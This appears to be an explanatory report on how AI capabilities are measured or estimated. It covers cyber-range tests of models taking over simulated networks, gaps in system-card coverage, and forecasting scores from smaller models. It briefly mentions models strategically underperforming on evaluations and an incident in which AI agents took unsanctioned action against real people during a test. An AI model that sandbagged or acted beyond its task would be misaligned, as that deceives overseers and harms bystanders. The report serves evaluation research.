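# Estimated and measured AI capabilities, and how evaluation coverage changes between releases

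## What counts as measuring a capability and what counts as estimating it

A capability evaluation is an attempt to establish what an AI system can do, such as prove a theorem, write working software or help someone make a weapon. Developers, government bodies and specialist firms evaluate large AI models before release, and developers use the findings to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Some findings are *measured results*, which are scores from running a stated test on a stated version of the model under stated conditions. Others are *estimated results*, which are claims about a capability inferred from other evidence, such as an older model's score or the speed at which scores have been rising. Both kinds appear in the same documents, sometimes in the same sentence, and readers cannot always tell them apart.

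### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's computer network and take control of it without human help. The government can get an answer in five ways, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Way to answer | What the evaluator works from | What has to hold for the answer to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Attempts by the model itself at a simulated attack | The simulation resembles the networks that matter |
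| Test a related model | Attempts by an earlier version or a sibling | The two models differ little in this ability |
| Extrapolate from smaller models | Scores of small models trained by the same recipe | The pattern continues at the larger size |
| Infer from other benchmarks | The model's scores on other tasks | Those tasks and the attack draw on the same skills |
| Extend a trend over time | Scores of past models, by date | Progress keeps its pace |

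The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured cyber capabilities directly in April 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

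A quicker way to estimate a model's capability is to test a close relative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a *system card*, a developer's report on the tests and safeguards for a release. It covers updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but its cyber scores come from near-final checkpoints, which are copies saved late in training. OpenAI applied those scores to the launched models on the grounds that it had added no training meant to advance cyber skills in between. That seems reasonable for such close relatives, but even versions of one model can differ. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never finished it. The error can be much larger across model generations. *Assessing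 GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same set of full-attack scenarios, so an estimate based on Sol's score would have been less than half of Astra's measured rate.

Developers can also estimate a larger model's capability from small models. They train a series of small models, record how the scores rise with the amount of computing used, and extend the fitted formula (a *scaling law*) to the size they plan to build. This is difficult for network attacks because small models that never get past the opening steps all score zero on full takeover, which leaves no trend to extend. Counting completed steps, as AISI does alongside full takeovers, shows smaller differences in capability.

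The fourth route uses scores from other benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models. It is a *proxy benchmark* when evaluators use its score to estimate an ability that nobody tested. For network attacks, the usual proxies are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, but AISI cautions that even these test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. Strong results on such challenges can fail to carry over to more realistic tests. In OpenAI's August results, Luna cleared the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability on capture-the-flag challenges, but fell short on a benchmark of real-world web vulnerabilities and failed 5 of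 13 simulated network scenarios.

People can also disagree about what proxies show. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The results on The Last Ones support their argument, since GPT-5.5 also solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, but those on Cooling Tower do not, since the newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to finish it.

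Finally, the government can extend a trend. AISI labels each task in a set of narrow cyber exercises with the time a human expert would need, then calculates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they belonged to a new, faster trend.

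### Why a test score is a floor

The direct test looks like the one answer free of inference, but it is not quite that. A model's score depends on *elicitation*: the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that the evaluator uses to bring out its best performance. A weak effort produces a low score from a strong model. OpenAI therefore describes its own evaluations as a "lower bound", because more prompting, further fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out behaviour that its tests did not. (The same system card speaks of testing at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound". The two statements fit together if the upper bound refers only to the settings OpenAI offers, and the lower bound to everything that anyone might later try.)

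In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so that results stay comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 fully solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so a reader who saw only the capped score would have underrated it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that elicitation makes more difference than the model version on certain tasks. The paper concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

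*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a third party with better tools, more computing power or different intuitions about a model can also exceed the developer's capability figure, and that models can strategically underperform on the tests meant to characterise them. The paper recommends that developers publish capability as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. Few evaluators have described those conditions well. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they covered each part of the evaluation's context, using a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 0.35 for describing the access and resources they had.

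*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition from philosophy that says a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A test records performance, and competence must always be inferred from it. Success is much stronger evidence that a system has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators routinely skip this inference and treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means.

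A lower bound on what a model can do in a test is not necessarily a lower bound on what it can do elsewhere, though. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the two models could do in this network with more effort, but not of what they could do against a well-defended real company, because several features of the test made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists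 them: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to intrusions, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Measurement and estimation are therefore better understood as two ends of a scale. The Zero Energy runs are near the measurement end when the claim is about Zero Energy, and further from it when the claim is about companies in general. A test on a near-final checkpoint is a short way from the measurement end, a proxy benchmark is further away, and a trend line for a model that nobody has built is at the estimation end.

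Decisions about safeguards usually fall between measurement and estimation because they depend on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protection. Developers define these levels in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No single score corresponds to that definition, so OpenAI picks tests and sets cut-off scores that it calls indicative. For the Critical level in biology, one test asks a model to find the single protein among five candidates that binds to a target. OpenAI says only that this skill "may be a proxy" for some biological design capabilities. Even after running every planned test, OpenAI would still have to infer whether a model had reached the threshold. Sometimes it can't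 infer a definite yes or no. In August 2026, when Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Why evaluators estimate at all

The simplest reason to estimate a capability instead of measuring it is that the model does not exist yet. A government deciding today how to prepare for next year's cyberattacks cannot test next year's models. AISI says this is why it tracks the pace of progress.

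Tests also take time and skilled people. Running them is fairly cheap. A median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. But AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Comparing models with humans also requires experts. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set the expert baseline for one biology test and 12 for another. AISI has timed human experts on little more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. Testers also have little time before a release. Constantin dates AISI's runs on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra to the four days from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on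 17 November.

Some abilities are dangerous to test. During an AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, anyone who needed AISI's judgement on those risks had to rely on inference.

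The remaining reason is *saturation*, which occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag set. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even under the token limit, and without the limit success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A saturated test still shows the minimum a model can do, but not how much more it can do. For example, despite its near-perfect score on OpenAI's set, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy in AISI's runs, though AISI and OpenAI may not have tested the same version. Building harder tests helps for a while. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

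These constraints are common, and an evaluator who refused to estimate under them would often have nothing to report. Estimates cause problems when readers mistake them for test results.

### How coverage drifts

*Evaluation coverage* is the set of abilities, risks, model versions and conditions that an assessment tests. *Coverage drift* is change in that set between releases, whether or not the developer announces it. Drift can widen an assessment as well as narrow it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI for the first time published dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18. Narrowing takes three forms, and a careful reader can find a small example of each in OpenAI's August system card.

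OpenAI skipped one of its three biology tests for the Critical level. The verdict followed a majority rule, and the other two tests had already come in below their cut-offs, so the third could not change it. This reasoning is sound for the verdict, but it leaves the updated models without a score on the skipped test, and a later reader who wants to follow the ability from release to release will find a gap.

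A developer can infer a model's capability from other results instead of testing it directly. OpenAI did not evaluate Sol for AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research, because Sol's scores on several general tests were similar to those of the July version, which OpenAI had placed below its High level.

A test can also keep its name while its content or conditions change, which is harder to spot. In OpenAI's table of simulated network attacks, Sol has a combined pass rate of 83.3%, in the same row as 92.3% for GPT-5.5 and 76.9% for the older GPT-5.3 Codex. Sol's rate is based on 12 scenarios, while the other two are based on 13. If Sol had attempted the missing scenario and failed, it would have tied with GPT-5.3 Codex. Graders and datasets also change between releases, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier system cards.

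Estimation and drift in test coverage reinforce each other. Evaluators have the most reason to drop a test that is saturated, slow or dangerous, and the same difficulty is a reason to estimate the result instead. Because the estimate answers the same question as the test, the summary need not change. OpenAI's August summary rates the updated models High in biology and chemistry, High in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. All three ratings have the same form, but the biology rating rests on tests of the updated models, the cybersecurity rating rests on tests of near-final checkpoints, and the self-improvement rating doesn't rest on any self-improvement test. OpenAI discloses this difference in one sentence much further down.

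This gets worse if a developer judges each release by its similarity to the one before. With each release, the last actual test is one more release out of date, and differences too small to justify a new test individually can add up to a large one. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state when a result goes out of date, for instance after substantial fine-tuning, and whether they will repeat the test.

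## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller training runs

Large training runs cost too much for developers to tune by trial and error, so they experiment on small models and use the results to predict how the large one will turn out. They are best at predicting *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but nobody can tell from a loss of 0.75 whether a model can write software. A *downstream score* measures how well the model performs a task like that, and developers can predict it much less reliably from small models.

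### From small models to a predicted score

The usual procedure has two steps. Developers predict the large model's loss from its size and training data, then convert that loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give an unusually complete example because they published all their fitted parameters. They wanted to predict how two open models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. (The names give the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in billions.)

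The researchers first trained 16 small models, which they call a ladder. The models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained each size on four amounts of text. The small models had the same architecture and data mix as the two target models, and all 16 together used about 1% of the targets' computing.

They then measured each small model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions and fitted a power law to the results:

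$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. Developers who use only training compute, C, can write a simpler version, L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative.

The second formula converts loss into accuracy. A weak model has a high loss and does no better than guessing, while a strong model has a low loss and an accuracy close to 100%. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, connects the two:

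$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, k sets how steep it is, and a and b set its upper and lower limits. To predict a large model's score, the developer puts its planned size and data into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

For MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Bhagia and colleagues obtained L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45 and Acc = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))). The 7B model has 6.9 billion parameters (N) and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens (D), so these rounded formulas give a loss (L) of about 0.75 and an accuracy of about 52%. Their error figures imply that the model actually scored about 49%. Their own prediction, made with unrounded coefficients and exponents, was off by 0.6 percentage points. Rounding matters this much because N is so large. Changing the first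 exponent from 0.230 to 0.226 lowers the predicted accuracy by about 1.5 points.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known use of this approach on a leading commercial model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes two predictions that the company made while GPT-4 was still in training. One was of the model's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

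The other prediction was about HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Here OpenAI did not go through loss at all. It fitted a measure of success directly to compute:

$$-\text{mean}(\log \text{pass rate}) = a\,C^{-k}$$

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates amounts to taking their geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average and drops sharply if the model almost always fails some problems. For example, pass rates of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50% and a geometric mean of 30%.

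Suppose, for illustration, that the left-hand side is 3.0 for a small model, which means a geometric-mean pass rate of about 5%. If k is 0.20, then 1,000 times more compute multiplies the 3.0 by 1,000^(−0.20), or about 0.25. The result is 0.75, or a pass rate of about 47%. But developers have to estimate k from a limited number of small models. The pass rate will be 40% if k is really 0.17 and 54% if it is 0.23. This uncertainty matters much less with only ten times more compute, where the same two values of k give 13% and 17%.

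OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended, so it could not adjust them to fit the result. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models had found them. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

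The forecast left out very hard problems because pass rates close to zero are difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI included only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore covered abilities the small models already had to some degree, and it could not have predicted when GPT-4 would start solving a problem that none of the smaller models had solved.

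Scores on individual problems were also less regular than the average, and OpenAI notes that they sometimes got worse with scale. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from it would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### How accurate the predictions are

In the ladder study, Bhagia and colleagues' predictions across eight tests were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. They came within about 2 points on MMLU and on three tests of everyday reasoning, but missed by 10.4 and 11.1 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They had excluded two other tests because the results were too noisy, so the remaining eight were probably easier to predict than most.

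A developer can identify in advance which tests' scores will be hard to predict by checking how much a small model's results fluctuate over its last ten saved checkpoints, since tests with large fluctuations tended to have large prediction errors. Training the ladder of small models with less compute also makes predictions less accurate. With the full ladder, the prediction of the 7B model's MMLU accuracy was off by 1.3% of the true value. With a ladder that used only 0.1% of the target's compute, the error was about 12%.

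Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that developers should skip the loss step for test scores generally. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy, Q, directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Krajewski and colleagues use a formula close to OpenAI's HumanEval formula, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms. It assumes a fixed ratio of training data to model size. For multiple-choice tests, they rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks.

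The researchers also tried the two-step method on their own models. Its predictions were off by an average of 6.4% of the true score with a sigmoid and 6.7% with a straight line, compared with 2.0% for the direct formula. They say the errors compound because converting the predicted loss to accuracy amplifies any mistake in it. The paper presents these figures as averages over all twelve benchmarks, but the direct formula's figure matches the average over only five, all multiple-choice, so the comparison may not cover programming or maths.

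Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, because their average error rose above 30 points when they merged their two formulas into one. The studies differ enough that both results can be right. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the merged formula's seven free parameters to only 16 finished models, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct formula's two parameters to far more runs. Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated much further, to targets that used about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast suggests that a direct formula can work for even larger extrapolations, at least on problems that small models sometimes solve.

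These three studies all report results on tests that the researchers selected. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) instead examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved along a simple, smooth curve as loss fell on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, stayed flat and then rose steeply, or fell as models improved.

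Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the study by Lourie and colleagues as evidence that only a minority of downstream scaling laws extrapolate reliably. That goes a little beyond what the study did. It classified how well a curve fits existing results, but did not fit the curve to small models and check it against larger ones, so the 39% is not a success rate for predictions. A sigmoid might predict some of the tasks with a steep rise, and some of the 18 smooth curves might bend at a larger scale. Still, the study is good evidence that a developer cannot assume a new test will follow a simple curve.

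A scaling law that holds in one laboratory may fail in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups that had trained models on some of the same data and run some of the same tests. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers must check the law in their own setting before relying on it.

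### Why the conversion from loss to score breaks down

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because a model's loss on a question depends on the probability it gives to the correct answer, while its accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 40% to the correct answer out of four. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong answer has 20% and the model gets the question right. If it all goes to one wrong answer, the model gets the question wrong, even though its loss is the same.

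Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer, but for only 40% when they measured that probability relative to the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Using more questions does not solve the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong answers don't cancel out. To predict accuracy properly, a developer would need to forecast the probability of every wrong answer to every question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible but leave it to future work.

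The format of the questions also affects how well scores can be predicted. In their main results, Bhagia and colleagues scored the full text of each possible answer, a format in which even small models can do better than chance. More often, evaluators list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, and small models tend to guess at random. In this format, the 7B model's accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose sharply at around 70,000 steps and then grew slowly. The ladder models didn't help predict this, so Bhagia and colleagues used checkpoints from the first half of the 7B target model's training and the first quarter of the 13B's. The resulting predictions for MMLU were within 0.4 points, but the developer would already have paid for much of the large training run.

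#### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about what such sudden rises mean. In 2022, Wei and colleagues popularised the term *emergent abilities* for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, which would make them impossible to predict from small models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps can result from how a test is scored. If only a perfect answer earns credit, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap.

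AISI's 32-step simulated attack, The Last Ones, shows how this could happen if we assume, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of succeeding at each step and must complete all of them in a row.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

An evaluator who gave each model ten attempts would probably see no complete attacks from the first two models and several from the last. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, but an evaluator who counted completed steps would have expected it.

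Better scoring does not remove every jump, though. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some abilities become predictable only after loss falls below a certain level. Lourie and colleagues cite later research in which some breakthroughs persisted under other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found in 2024 that the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gave each answer, did little to restore the connection with compute.

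Whichever side is right, a forecaster has no trend to extend if the small models all score zero. Counting the steps each model completes can provide a trend, but a developer deciding on safeguards may need to know how often the large model will complete the whole attack. The forecaster must then convert the success rate per step into a success rate for the whole attack, and as the table shows, small errors in the first lead to large errors in the second.

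#### Changes in data and training

The relation between loss and score also depends on the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. In a more extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues found that models trained only on general web text did no better than chance on code and maths.

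*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence that models with the same loss have similar capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if their size and architecture differ. This is compatible with the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores even if nobody knows how the score will change when loss falls further. But since the evidence applies to models trained on the same data, a developer who changes the data mix for the large run can no longer count on the relation fitted to the small runs.

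The formulas above describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Krajewski and colleagues warn that this post-training can change downstream accuracy and may require different formulas. Bhagia and colleagues checked their predictions against models that had not even finished the last stage of pretraining.

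In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. That finding may not hold for reasoning models. Patel and colleagues tested the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think on five difficult reasoning tests over the course of its post-training, and left out a sixth because the model barely improved on it. A formula based only on pretraining compute cannot account for gains made after pretraining.

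### Forecasting from expert solutions

Patel and colleagues propose replacing loss on general text with measures closer to the task. They take a written solution to a test problem, from a human expert or a strong AI model, and feed it to the model they want to assess. For each token in the solution, they record how well the model predicted it, for example whether it was among the model's five most likely guesses. Combining ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 *proxy metrics*. Unlike proxy benchmarks, these don't require the model to solve anything. A model that always fails a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step when given the earlier steps, so a proxy metric can show progress while the test score stays at zero.

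They tested the idea in three ways, one of which was to rank 18 existing reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. On tests held back when choosing a combination of proxy metrics, the combination's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with only 0.36 for loss on general web text. The combination is useful for choosing between models, but it predicts their order, not their scores.

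In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used tiny models, with 4 to 90 million parameters, to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model, judged by ten multiple-choice tests. With the best proxy metric, they picked the better dataset in more than 85% of pairs, using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Developers would need roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy using the small models' test scores.

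The remaining experiment comes closest to forecasting a capability. It used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict the model's accuracy on the same kind of multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error was 2.4 points when predicting from proxy metrics, 5.9 from loss and 5.5 from compute.

The advantage was less consistent than these averages suggest. Proxy metrics gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, their prediction missed by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exact. Proxy metrics did better overall because they avoided the worst failures, such as on ARC-Challenge, where the prediction from loss missed by 13 points. The experiment also followed one model through its own training, and Patel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same regularity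 holds across models of different sizes. For post-training, they showed that the proxy metrics follow a predictable curve, but they did not forecast the test scores.

### Which abilities these methods have been tested on

Developers have reasonable evidence for some kinds of task and none for others.

| Ability | How far researchers extrapolated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (loss) | 10,000 times more compute, for GPT-4 | High accuracy, according to OpenAI |
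| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge and everyday reasoning | About 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model | Average error of about 4 points, largest 11 |
| Python programming problems (HumanEval) | 1,000 times more compute for GPT-4, up to 6.7 times for Apple's models | Accurate on most groups of problems for GPT-4, error of 1.7 points for Apple's models |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Up to 6.7 times more compute | Error of 5.6 points |
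| Competition maths, graduate-level science and difficult programming | No forecast of scores, only a ranking of existing models | Correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking |
| Long tasks with tools, long documents and open-ended writing | Not tested | None |

Most of the successful forecasts are for tests that no longer reveal much about leading models. In 2023, GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag, one of the everyday reasoning tests, and 96% on ARC-Challenge. The bottom two rows are more relevant to what new models might be able to do. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their method can extrapolate scores on hard reasoning tests, or that it works at all for agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

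None of these studies tried to forecast a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. Such tasks combine several conditions under which the forecasts fail: small models score near zero, success often depends on completing a long series of steps, and post-training may account for much of the improvement. A developer could still use small models to predict a component skill, such as writing short programs, but that score would only be a proxy for the dangerous capability.

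## Inferring scores from the published results of other models

Predicting a large model's score from small training runs requires small models built by the same recipe, and usually only the developer has those. Outsiders can instead collect the published scores of many models on many benchmarks in a table, work out how the scores correlate, and use those correlations to predict missing scores. This costs very little and can draw on thousands of models, but the forecaster has no control over how developers trained those models or which results they chose to publish.

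### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, everyday reasoning, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. A family is a series of models that share a recipe but differ in size, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B.

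Ruan and colleagues first compressed the table with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. They interpret these three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Three numbers per model, written S, can therefore replace eight scores with little loss.

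Next they related S to training compute, C, separately within each family f:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Here m is a model, θ measures how much the family gains from extra compute, and ν sets its starting level. The relation for the first component was close to a straight line in each family (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The approach assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the same few abilities.

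Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve, σ, that converts S into the score Y on a new test:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

Suppose S is a single number and the fitted curve is Y = σ(2S − 4). Models with an S of 1, 2 and 3 would then score 12%, 50% and 88%. If S rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute, and one family's S is 0.5 higher than another's at the same compute because it has better data, the first family will reach 50% with about a third as much compute.

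If someone has run a new model on the eight standard benchmarks, those scores give S, and the last formula predicts the model's score on a test that nobody has run it on. This formalizes the use of a proxy benchmark. If the model does not exist yet, the forecaster has to estimate S from its planned compute, which is possible only if its family already includes several models.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included four that earlier researchers had called emergent. The curves predicted where accuracy would start to rise sharply, even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance, and they were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and when they checked them that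 September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were again accurate.

They also predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, after holding out the top 10% of models on each. Predictions based on the weaker models were accurate for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and they relied heavily on programming scores. This is encouraging, but three held-out results are weak evidence about agents in general.

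The method is also useful to test designers. Ruan and colleagues found that running a new test on 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curve as running it on all 47.

### What a compute budget can buy

A developer planning a training run may be more interested in how high a score it can hope for than in what an average model would get. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training methods. They mainly use the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of thousands of openly downloadable models, based on the same six tests, that ran until March 2025. They add 2,400 models that they tested themselves, released as late as March 2026.

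For each test, they fit a curve that 98% of models should fall on or below at any given level of compute:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which places the curve near the top of the data. Using the 98th percentile instead of the single best score keeps a few unusual results from determining the curve.

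The curves give these attainable accuracies for 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training), which is about what a 13-billion-parameter model needs to train on 13 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% |
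| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

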